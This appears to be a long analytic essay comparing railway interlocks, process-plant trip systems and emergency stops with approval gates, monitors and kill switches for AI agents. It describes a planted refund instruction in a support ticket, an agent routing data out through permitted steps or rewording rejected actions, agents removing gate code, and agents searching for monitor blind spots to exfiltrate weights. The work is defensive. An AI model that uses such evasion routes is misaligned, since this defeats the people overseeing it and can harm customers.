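The nearest counterpart to an interlock for an AI agent is an action gate, which blocks a payment, a deletion or an email until some condition holds, usually that a person has approved it. Developers usually get these gates from an agent framework, a ready-made library for building the harness. The July study *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of these frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

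He tested four promises. The vendors don't state them as formal guarantees, but he argues that the names and documentation of the controls imply them:

1. While the agent waits for a decision, no action under the gate's control goes ahead.
2. A rejected action never happens.
3. After a pause, each action happens at most once.
4. Once the operator has seen that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

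In most of his tests, he replaced the AI model with small programs that requested fixed actions, and he logged when each action took effect. None of the six frameworks met all the guarantees that applied to it.

| Test | Where the promise failed | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI | Nowhere (CrewAI asks for review only after the action) |
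| Rejection | The same five | Nowhere (same exception) |
| Resuming after a pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Cancellation | All six, for at least one kind of tool | |
| Timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft | LlamaIndex, OpenAI; CrewAI only technically |

The approval failures come from running actions in parallel. Suppose an agent asks in one turn to delete a customer's account, which needs approval, and to email the customer that the account is gone. The framework pauses the deletion but sends the email without waiting. By the time a person rejects the deletion, the customer has already received the email.

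To find out when this happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request, but on a different branch, went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. LangGraph therefore stops at the end of the current step, so a faster human decision would not prevent the other actions in that step.

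The cancellation failures have a different cause. Many tools run in a separate thread that the framework can't interrupt, so it reports the run as cancelled while the thread carries on and sends the payment. A railway interlocking would keep the points locked during this interval. When a tool exceeds its time limit, CrewAI waits for the action to finish before reporting a timeout, which technically keeps the fourth promise but doesn't prevent the action. The OpenAI Agents SDK handles one such case better, because it doesn't let a developer put a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

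### The 215 leaks

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times across three tasks, chosen because they tended to produce the problem. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, or about 18%, an action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model never requested the actions together and had none.

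The test's setup makes these numbers less alarming. The models had asked for a consequential action, such as a transfer, in the same turn as a harmless lookup, and Khan's test program put the consequential action on one branch and the approval pause on another. If a developer had put the approval directly before the transfer, the transfer should have waited, as all 363 such actions did in the random workflows, and only the lookup would have gone ahead. The 215 runs show how often these models bundle their requests on tasks picked to encourage it, and they confirm that LangGraph doesn't hold back one branch while a neighbouring branch waits for approval.

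Bundling is more dangerous when both actions are consequential. Khan looked for this in a customer-service benchmark that he hadn't written. GPT-4o requested two or more such actions at once in nine of the 52 turns where it requested any, and Claude never did. On five tasks that each called for two consequential steps, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan also collected 13 public reports of stop controls failing, but none describes an action that ran while a person was deciding, so he calls the gap latent.

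An attacker could trigger it on purpose. Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and gave the ticket to each of four models 100 times. In 121 of the 400 runs, the model requested the refund alongside other actions, and each time the refund went through during the pause.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, called SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. A short piece of code around each tool submits the action and carries it out only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate checks the following in order:

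1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this action has already gone ahead once, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, nor did any of the 400 with the planted instruction. To check that the gate didn't also block legitimate work, Khan ran 20 customer-service episodes in which it approved everything automatically. The gate released all 20 consequential actions, with a typical delay of about a millisecond.

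The design also avoids the Cambrian failure. SoundGate can write each release, rejection and cancellation to disk before answering, so they survive a crash. It doesn't save requests awaiting approval, but losing one is safe because the agent has to submit it again. If the record is damaged anywhere except in the last entry, SoundGate refuses to start. If the gate is down, the code around each tool treats the lack of an answer as a refusal.

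All of this assumes what security engineers call complete mediation, meaning that every action with an outside effect must pass through the gate. A tool that someone forgot to connect to the gate is like the old wire at Clapham, because its actions can bypass the gate even when the gate is working perfectly.

As with the wire, testing the gate won't reveal the bypass. Khan provides a program that searches the code for tools that aren't connected to the gate, but it can miss some. A stronger measure is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails the first time anyone uses it, which alerts the developer. The block doesn't cover files or memory that the tools share with other programs, so Khan restricts those too. The restrictions also have to be kept where the agent can't change them, since an agent that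 can edit its own tools could remove the code that submits actions to the gate.

### Harm through permitted steps

A railway interlocking covers a fixed layout. A junction with 40 possible routes has 780 pairs of routes, and engineers can decide whether each pair conflicts before the first train runs. Their list stays correct until somebody changes the track. The conditions that an interlocking checks are also physical facts, such as the position of a rail. An approval gate on an AI's actions shows only that somebody approved the request, and that person may have misunderstood it.

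An agent's possible actions are much harder to list. Imagine a company that wants to keep its customer list private, so its gate holds any email with an attachment to an outside address. The agent can also copy files, change who may open a folder, and send ordinary emails without approval. Its task is to get some sales figures to a consultant by noon, and the customer list is in the same spreadsheet. The gate holds the email and nobody answers. The agent then:

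1. copies the spreadsheet into a new folder,
2. opens the folder to anyone with the link, and
3. emails the link to the consultant.

The gate allows all three steps, and the customer list leaves the company. The agent needn't have intended harm, because it was only looking for another way to finish the job, which is what makes agents useful. The company could add a rule about links, but the agent might then paste the data into the body of an email.

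Complete mediation doesn't help here, because every step did pass through the gate. A monitor that evaluates the agent's behaviour as a whole might detect the pattern, but it would be estimating what the agent is doing rather than proving that a condition holds.

Unlike a train, an agent can also respond to a refusal by changing its request. SoundGate keeps a rejected action rejected only if it recognises the action when the agent tries it again. If it identifies actions by their details, then after a £450 refund is rejected, it would treat a £449 refund as a new action. It would hold that request too, but a person would have to reject each variation, and might eventually approve one out of fatigue.

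The usual reply is to give the agent fewer permissions. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 3.2 million possible five-step sequences, even before counting different files and recipients, while an agent with five permitted actions has 3,125. Khan similarly points out that planted instructions can make an agent use only the tools that the developer has provided.

Narrow permissions can also remove the need to check sequences of actions. Suppose the agent in the example could only read the spreadsheet, write a summary and email it to colleagues. None of these actions can send anything outside the company, so no sequence of them can either, unless a colleague or another program passes the data on. An engineer can check the three actions, much as a signal engineer checks pairs of routes, and the result doesn't depend on how clever the agent is.

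Narrow permissions work best for agents with a specific job. Many coding agents have a tool that runs any command they write, and that single permission covers everything the machine can reach. The engineer then has to restrict the machine itself, by limiting its files, its network connections and the accounts it can open. Narrow permissions would also make the agent in the example less useful, since it could no longer send the consultant anything, even the sales figures it was supposed to deliver.

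## Independent trip systems and how often they fail

An interlock blocks an action before it starts. Process plants also need protection that acts once something has gone wrong, for example when a tank keeps filling after it should have stopped. They use a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves used only to trip the plant.

### From sensor to valve

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a storage tank whose ordinary control system measures the level and adjusts a valve to set the rate of filling. If that valve sticks open, the tank can overflow. A separate trip system guards against this, typically as follows:

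1. A second sensor measures the level.
2. A separate logic unit compares the reading with a fixed limit.
3. If the level passes the limit, the logic unit cuts the current to a shutdown valve, and a spring closes it.
4. The valve stays shut until somebody has found the cause and reset the system.

The trip equipment is separate because it is usually needed when the ordinary controls have failed. If both systems shared a sensor, a stuck reading could cause an overflow and also keep the trip system from detecting it. The US Department of Energy (DOE 2015) generally doesn't count the ordinary control system as a layer of protection for safety-significant functions. When it does, it counts that system only once, however many trip circuits the plant has.

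### The missing padlock at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, was filling with petrol. The official report, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, describes two devices for tracking the level: a gauge that staff watched from the control room, and an independent switch, higher up, that should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded an alarm.

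The gauge stuck, and because the control room's alarms took their readings from it, they did not sound as the petrol rose. The switch also failed to work. Petrol poured out of the vents in the roof and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at about six in the morning. The explosion injured more than forty people but killed nobody, partly because it was a Sunday.

The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position. According to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield, 11 December 2005*, the supplier never explained to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator why the padlock mattered, so nobody fitted it. Without the padlock the switch could not work, and the computer that controlled the valves could not distinguish a disabled switch from a working one on a tank that still had room.

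The gauge was known to have stuck on and off since August, and *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) counts 14 faults in the tank gauging in three months. If the switch had worked, the stuck gauge would have been only a nuisance. The two devices were physically separate and failed for different mechanical reasons, but both depended on the site's maintenance, which did not deal properly with either.

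### How often a trip system fails to act

Engineers rate a trip system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Hidden faults usually contribute most to this probability, because staff can repair faults that are immediately apparent. Technicians look for hidden faults with proof tests, for example by simulating a high level in a tank and checking that the valve closes.

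Suppose one channel, from sensor to valve, develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of *λ* a year, and technicians test it every *τ* years. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is about *λt*. Averaging this over the whole interval gives:

probability of failure on demand ≈ *λτ*/2

A channel that develops 0.02 faults a year and is tested yearly would fail to respond to about one demand in 100. Most tests would find no fault. For a component with a slightly lower fault rate, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that yearly tests would go on for about 56 years before finding the first fault. A site with 25 such components would find one about every two years.

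One-out-of-two voting adds a second channel and lets either one trip the plant, so the system misses a demand only if both have failed. The chance of that at time *t* is (*λt*)², which averages to (*λτ*)²/3, or about 0.00013. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives 0.0001, which is slightly too low because both channels are most likely to be faulty at the same time of year, just before their test.

This result assumes that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure disables both at once, for example when a technician miscalibrates both sensors on the same afternoon. If a fraction *β* of each channel's faults are of this kind, then:

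probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − *β*)*λτ*)²/3 + *βλτ*/2

With *β* at 10%, the first term is 0.00011 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, eight times as high as for independent channels. Adding channels would barely help, since the second term doesn't depend on how many there are.

Engineers call *β* the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts it at roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when the channels share their surroundings, design or maintenance. If *β* were 50%, the pair would miss about one demand in 200, still half as many as a single channel would miss.

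### Voting and spurious trips

Voting involves the same trade-off as the two relays. The table compares four schemes, assuming that each channel raises a false alarm once every ten years and takes a week to repair (both invented figures), and that 10% of false alarms also share a cause.

| Channels needed for a trip | Failure on demand, if independent | Failure on demand, 10% shared | Average time between spurious trips, 10% shared |
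|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 5 years |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | 0.019 | 97 years |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 91 years |

Two-out-of-three voting keeps both failures on demand and spurious trips low. A false alarm trips the plant only if a second channel also gives one before technicians repair the first. When failures from shared causes are counted, the scheme is only slightly more likely to fail on demand than one-out-of-two voting, and it has about one-seventeenth as many spurious trips.

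The industry sorts these probabilities into safety integrity levels. Level 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 runs from 0.0001 down to 0.00001. The one-out-of-two pair would reach level 3 if its channels were independent, but the shared causes of failure put it in level 2.

A level applies to the whole chain, so engineers add the failure probabilities of the sensors, the logic and the valves. If a plant doubles its sensors but keeps a single valve with a failure probability of 0.01, the total is at least 0.011 and the chain only reaches level 1. These are approximations. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas from the main international standard, which also include detected faults and repair times.

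### Imperfect tests and bypasses

A proof test finds faults only in the functions it exercises. Suppose the yearly test checks the sensor and the logic but never closes the valve fully, and so misses a tenth of the hidden faults. If those faults remain until an overhaul every ten years, a single channel's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.019, and the missed faults account for slightly more than half of it.

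Technicians find shared faults sooner if they test the two channels six months apart and check both whenever they find a fault in one. In the example with 10% shared causes, this roughly halves the pair's failure probability, to about 0.0006.

Tests and repairs can also remove protection. To work on a sensor without tripping the plant, technicians often bypass it by setting the trip logic to ignore it. Bypassing both channels for one day a year adds 1/365, or about 0.0027, to the pair's failure probability, which is more than twice the original 0.0011. If somebody forgets to remove the bypass for a month, it adds about 0.08.

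Lundteigen and Rausand work through an example in which a repair takes a month. With both channels out of service, the repair contributes 0.0015, compared with 0.000026 from hidden faults. Isolating only the faulty channel reduces the repair's contribution to 0.000037 in their table, but that figure omits a factor in their formula. Including it gives about 0.000007. The plant can avoid this risk by shutting down during the repair, but this stops production.

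### Triton and the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers. Each controller had three processors and acted on the result that at least two of them agreed on. The attackers used malware, which investigators named Triton, to load their own code onto the controllers. A physical key on each controller could have blocked the change, but staff had left it in the "program" position.

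In August, some of the controllers detected that their processors' copies of the program didn't match and tripped the plant, which exposed the attack. Voting protects against one bad processor, but the attackers could write to all three. If the new code had loaded cleanly, the processors would have agreed.

An attack like this also invalidates the usual way of calculating risk. If a tank overfills once in ten years and the trip system fails on 0.11% of demands, a serious overflow should happen about once in 9,000 years. This calculation assumes that overfilling and trip failures are independent, but an attacker who controls both the filling and the trip system can disable the trip system before overfilling the tank. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a British security agency's slogan that a system must be secure to be safe.

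### AI monitors that miss the same things

An AI company can build a trip system for an agent by having a second model watch it. The monitor reads a record of the agent's actions and assesses whether they are dangerous. If it judges that they are, ordinary software revokes the agent's credentials or kills its process. A monitor can also serve as an action gate, which decides whether to allow each action. With either design, two monitors should be much better than one if they miss different things.

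*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 560 dangerous actions that an agent might request. Two of the monitors, both Claude models from Anthropic, each missed 59 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, about six actions would have got past both, but 29 did. The calculation used for plant equipment gives a beta factor of about 46%.

A third Claude model reduced the 29 uncaught actions to 26. Adding Yang's other kind of monitor, a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, reduced the 26 to four. A model from OpenAI would have left five if it had been used instead of the rules. But it referred eight of the 21 actions it caught to a human, which helps only if a human is there to answer.

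The rules are not especially accurate, but they do well in combination because they work so differently from a language model. On one set of cases, mostly about cloud services, they missed 53%. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three models together had missed. A company that chose its monitors by individual scores would have thought the pack worthwhile. Yang does not call the rules and models independent, because the sample was too small to establish that.

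Software engineers knew long before language models that separately built systems can fail together. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to later theory, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Nuclear engineers had a similar worry about digital upgrades, and EPRI's *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004) treats software as a possible common cause of failure across several safety systems.

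Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Suppose that something the auditors share makes all of them miss a fault with probability *γ*, and that each otherwise misses it with probability *q*. Then *k* auditors all miss it with probability:

*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ

As *k* grows, the second term vanishes and *γ* remains. Fitting *γ* to the results from Yang's first two models gives about 4.8%, which predicts that 27 of the 560 actions would get past three such models, close to the 26 that did. Adding a hundred more models of the same kind would still let about 27 through. Part of this overlap is probably due to some actions being hard for all the models, rather than to shared training. Yang's estimates of that part range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

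Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models would never raise that above about 2.6. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found that human disagreement explained only a small part of the correlation.

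In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Better models may not make more independent errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A trip system could try to exploit this by stopping the AI whenever any monitor raises an alarm, but then it would also stop the AI for every false alarm.

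### Testing a monitor

An operator can proof-test a monitor by inserting a dangerous action and checking that the agent stops. This would reveal a crashed monitor or an expired password, much as a plant test reveals a seized valve. It would not reveal much about the monitor's blind spots, which have been there since it was installed. More frequent tests shrink the formula's *λτ*/2 term for hidden faults, but they don't shrink the blind spots.

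The monitor may also change between tests with little record of it, which would alarm a plant engineer if it happened to a sensor. In 50 of 112 batches for one model in Yang's study, the vendor's service supplied a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only trace was a single field in each call's record.

Even an intended change of version can alter the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on four of the 379 harmless ones. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. An earlier run, also listed as Sonnet 4.6 in Yang's records, used different instructions and larger batches. It missed 38 and raised six false alarms. A monitor's failure rate therefore applies only to the version and instructions tested, and a company that changes either needs to measure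 it again.

### Keeping AI outside the safety function

Plant designers who want to use AI can avoid many of these problems by keeping the trip independent of it. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that sorts uses of AI in safety-related systems into levels. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside the safety system. At level D, the AI is not part of the safety function and is separated well enough that it can't affect that function.

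The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A large language model would presumably be in class III. TR 5469 is guidance, not a standard, though a more detailed document, TS 22440, is in preparation.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes the design of a level D system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and predicts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional logic unit shuts down the refuelling when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air, whatever the AI has predicted. A bad prediction may still lead operators to act unnecessarily.

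The AI and the shutdown system share sensors in this design, so a sensor that reads too low would delay the shutdown and also make the AI's forecast too reassuring. The AI doesn't make the shutdown less reliable, but a safety engineer shouldn't count its forecast as a second, independent layer of protection.

An AI company could arrange its protection in the same way, with a language model watching an agent and alerting staff while a simple program with fixed limits performs the trip. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such simple guards for systems whose internal workings are hard to understand. A nuclear plant, for example, protects its reactor core using a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without tracking everything that happens in the core.

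### Integrity levels for frontier AI

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels already set out what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest that these may be a counterpart to safety integrity levels, and that industry standards for each hazard could make clearer what developers have to achieve and how to measure it.

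But the companies' levels mostly describe how dangerous a model could be, while an integrity level states how often the protection may fail. An outsider can check that number, and a customer can put it into a contract. In Yang's results, each of the first two Claude monitors had a miss rate of 10.5%, which would fall just short of level 1. One of them combined with the rules missed 1.3%, which would reach level 1, at least on those 560 actions.

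Higher levels quickly become hard to demonstrate. If a monitor catches every one of *n* independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. A perfect score on Yang's 560 actions would show only that the rate was below about 0.5%. Demonstrating level 4 by testing alone would require the monitor to catch at least 30,000 dangerous actions without a miss, all representative of what the agent will do in real use. Even that result would be unreliable if the agent recognised the tests and behaved differently during them.

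Integrity levels also apply to ordinary software. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that engineers use more rigorous development techniques for higher levels instead of measuring random failures. But many of those techniques don't work on learned models, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the remaining black-box tests give very low confidence.

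Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels, even in established industries, and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. More capable models may not be much more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

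A modest version of this idea seems worth adopting now. A developer could state a reliability target for each stop mechanism, count the causes of failure the mechanisms share, and publish the tests behind the number. Those tests might support a high level for a credential that expires or a valve that springs shut, but even level 1 would be a strong claim for a language model acting as a monitor.

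### When an agent searches for a miss

A missing padlock on a tank's switch does not cause the tank to overfill. But an agent with many ways to do a job may well end up using one that the monitor misses, because the others keep getting blocked.

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful options at random. The chance that at least one of *n* independent harmful options gets through is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten options, 63% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000. If the monitor were a hundred times better and missed only one harmful option in 10,000, the chance for 100 options would fall to 1%. But it would be 63% again for an agent that could try 10,000 options, and a language model can produce options with little compute.

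Real options are rarely independent. A hundred rewordings of one command will mostly pass or fail together, so they count as far fewer than 100 independent attempts. But an agent that learns from each refusal can search more effectively than one that picks options at random. Yang's measurements include neither effect, because nobody adapted the dangerous actions to get past the monitors, and Yang warns against relying on them when somebody does.

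The 63% figure also holds only if the agent can keep trying after the monitor refuses an option. A plant's shutdown valve stays shut until somebody resets it. If a monitor likewise stopped the agent permanently the first time it caught a harmful option, the agent would have to succeed on its first try, and would have a 1% chance of doing so.

The difficulty is false alarms. In Yang's main set of results, the best of the three Claude models raised them on about 1% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent taking 100 harmless actions would have a 65% chance of being stopped by mistake at least once. Yang's harmless cases include some deliberately difficult ones, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. Still, operators under pressure to get work done will be tempted to let the agent carry on after a refusal, which lets the search continue.

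An agent might also search for actions the monitor will let through without making any attempts the monitor can see. If both run on the same model, the agent can ask itself whether an action looks dangerous and request only those that don't. Because the two share blind spots, the agent's answers are a guide to what the monitor will let through. They are a poorer guide if the monitor is built on a different model.

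A simple physical limit leaves an agent far fewer loopholes to find. Suppose an independent meter cuts off a machine's network connection after the machine has sent one gigabyte in a day. The agent can try a thousand ways to disguise a ten-gigabyte copy of its weights, but the meter only counts bytes, so not even 1% of those disguises would get the whole copy out that day. The meter can still break, and the formulas used for valves also give the probability of that.

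The agent could try to change the limit instead, as the attackers did with Triton. Separate hardware helps, especially if changing the limit requires a physical key that somebody removes afterwards. The agent could also send one gigabyte a day for ten days, so the limit has to cover the total as well as the daily rate.

These limits only protect against harms that show up in the quantity they measure. A stolen password is a few bytes long, so a meter that allows a gigabyte will let it through. To catch it, the operator still needs something that can read the message, which brings back the 1% and the search.

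## How people are given the power to halt a system

A trip system reacts only to what its sensors measure. If a worker's sleeve catches in a conveyor belt, the motor may keep running at its normal speed and temperature, so somebody has to see the danger and stop the belt by hand. The machine's designers or regulators have to decide who may stop it and what should happen when someone does.

### The emergency stop button

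ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action be enough, such as hitting a button or pulling a cord. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It mustn't disable equipment that protects people, such as a mechanism for freeing someone caught in the machine. The usual device is a red button on a yellow background, and it works like this:

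1. Somebody presses the button, which locks in the pressed position.
2. The machine stops, either by losing power immediately or by braking under power first.
3. While the button stays in, the machine ignores every start command.
4. Somebody releases the button by hand.
5. The machine stays still until somebody gives a separate start command.

The last step protects anyone who is still inside the machine when a colleague releases the button.

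The standard doesn't allow an emergency stop to replace guards, because the stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. It also requires designers to keep people from mistaking the red button on an unplugged portable control panel for a working one, for example by using a button that lights up red only while it is connected.

Agent software often has a cancel function, but all six frameworks that Khan tested could report a run as cancelled while one of its tools kept running, so a machine builder could not sell such a function as an emergency stop.

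### Drivers who stop responding

A driver who has collapsed can't press a stop button, so many trains have a dead-man device, a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position. If the driver lets go, the brakes come on.

On 31 January 2003, the driver of a commuter train south of Sydney had a heart attack near Waterfall station. His train had a dead-man pedal, but the weight of his legs held it down. The train reached about 117 km/h and came off the track on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h. The driver and six passengers died.

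A guard at the back of the train had an emergency brake and didn't use it. The official inquiry thought he might have fallen asleep for a few seconds. An investigator also found that the railway's culture put the driver firmly in charge, which made it hard for a guard to intervene.

The pedal measured pressure, which its designers had taken as a sign that the driver was conscious. A vigilance device requires an action that an unconscious driver can't perform. If the driver hasn't touched any of the controls for a set time, a light comes on, followed by a buzzer. The train brakes unless the driver presses a button in response.

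This takes time, and a train at 117 km/h covers almost two kilometres in a minute. A shorter interval would stop the train sooner but interrupt a healthy driver more often. Drivers can also learn to press the button out of habit while paying little attention to the track.

People who supervise AI systems have the same weakness. Perez cites research showing that people lose attention when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and that supervisors tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong. If a reviewer approves every request, the approvals show only that someone is present. A company could test whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse, as airports do by adding fake weapon images to baggage scans.

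### Why the passenger alarm no longer stops the train

Since 1868, British law has required trains on longer runs to give passengers a way to contact the crew. For much of that time, pulling the cord or handle also applied the brakes.

On the London Underground, a passenger alarm between stations now alerts the driver, who normally carries on to the next platform. If there is smoke on board, a tunnel is one of the worst places to stop. Firefighters and paramedics can't easily reach the train, and frightened passengers may climb down beside live rails. The trains behind have to stop too, some of them in tunnels. An alarm still stops a train that has just begun to leave a platform, since staff can reach it there.

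A passenger who knows that something is wrong in the carriage can raise the alarm, but the driver decides where to stop because the driver knows where the train can do so safely. This arrangement relies on the driver answering the alarm.

On 25 August 2013, passengers on a Central line train noticed smoke and a burning smell as it pulled out of Holland Park station. Somebody set off an alarm, and the train stopped with most of its carriages still beside the platform. More alarms followed. The doors stayed locked for about four minutes, and passengers heard little or nothing from the driver and saw no staff. Thirteen people, including children, climbed out through the doors at the ends of the carriages and over the barriers between them, risking a fall onto the track.

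Britain's rail accident investigators traced the smell to an electrical fault in a motor. Somebody had reported the smell at the previous station, and controllers had asked staff at Holland Park to check it, but nobody held the train there so that they could. The alarm had stopped the train in a good place, but the passengers acted on their own because they thought nobody was dealing with the problem.

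### Who may shut down a chemical plant

An abrupt stop can be dangerous in a plant, so regulators are more cautious about who may order one. The US federal rule for plants with highly hazardous chemicals requires the employer to write down when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to assign responsibility for it to qualified operators.

California adopted its own rule for oil refineries in 2017. Five years earlier, at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, a pipe had ruptured and caught fire while staff were trying to deal with a leak without shutting down the unit. The California rule gives power to more people:

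| Person | Federal rule | California refinery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee or contractor | No stated power over a shutdown | May refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure, and may recommend a shutdown |
| Operator in charge of the unit | Shuts it down under the employer's procedure | May shut down all or part of it because of a process safety hazard |

Even in California, a contractor who smells gas can't shut down the refinery, but can ask an operator who has the authority to do so. The employer can't require the operator to wait for a manager's permission.

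Federal safety inspectors have less power to halt a process than the operator does. If they find an imminent danger and the employer won't act, the government has to ask a court for an order. Under the statute, the order can let workers stay on site to shut down a continuous process in a safe and orderly way.

### Misread hazards and unused buttons

Authority to stop a plant helps only if somebody recognises the emergency. On 15 November 2014, workers at DuPont's pesticide plant in La Porte, Texas, were trying to clear a blocked pipe that carried methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Some of the chemical flowed into the plant's vent pipes, where the pressure rose. The crew thought this was the familiar problem of ordinary liquid collecting in the vents, so they opened drain valves to let it out. Methyl mercaptan poured into the building. About 11 tonnes escaped, and four workers died, including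 some who had gone to help their colleagues.

In the fatal escalator accident at Somerville, near Boston, nobody could have misread the hazard in the same way. According to Perez, two riders briefly pulled at the trapped man, then moved on, while others walked past on the stairs alongside. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so indifference may not be the main explanation. The two riders who pulled at the man were trying to help and may not have thought of the button. If so, better signs and regular announcements could save lives, but giving more people permission to press it would not.

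### Who can stop what in AI

An AI incident can combine both problems, and the person who notices the harm may not control the equipment causing it. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call whoever has technical control of a stop its "intervention owner" and note that this need not be the company that developed or owns the technology.

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
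|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own hosted model, for one account or for everyone | Copies that others run from downloaded weights |
| Deployer | Its own agents, their credentials and their queued jobs | Agents run by other companies |
| Cloud provider | The chips and machines it rents out | Copies on anyone else's machines |
| Network operator | Traffic to and from particular addresses | Activity inside a machine, or an agent that changes address |
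| Government | Companies within its jurisdiction, by ordering any of the above to act | Systems abroad, and operators it can't identify |

Each of these can act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block one address or thousands, and a cloud provider can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone ordering a stop first work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

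During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, nobody there knew which developer to call. A list of emergency contacts at each developer would not have helped much until somebody found out.

How hard it is to stop an AI system depends a lot on how far it has spread. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one would be "almost impossible". Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, argues in the same article that companies also have to decide in advance how they will respond. They need a way to check who sent a stop command, or a stranger could shut down their agents.

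### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez searched about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for cases in which someone or something stopped the system. Two language models from different companies coded each incident separately, using rules he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents for analysis and found no stop in roughly 80% of them, which leaves about 240 with one.

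Perez also examined cases where a stop had been feasible but hadn't happened. In those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear legal authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or on their own, the technical means to stop them were usually missing.

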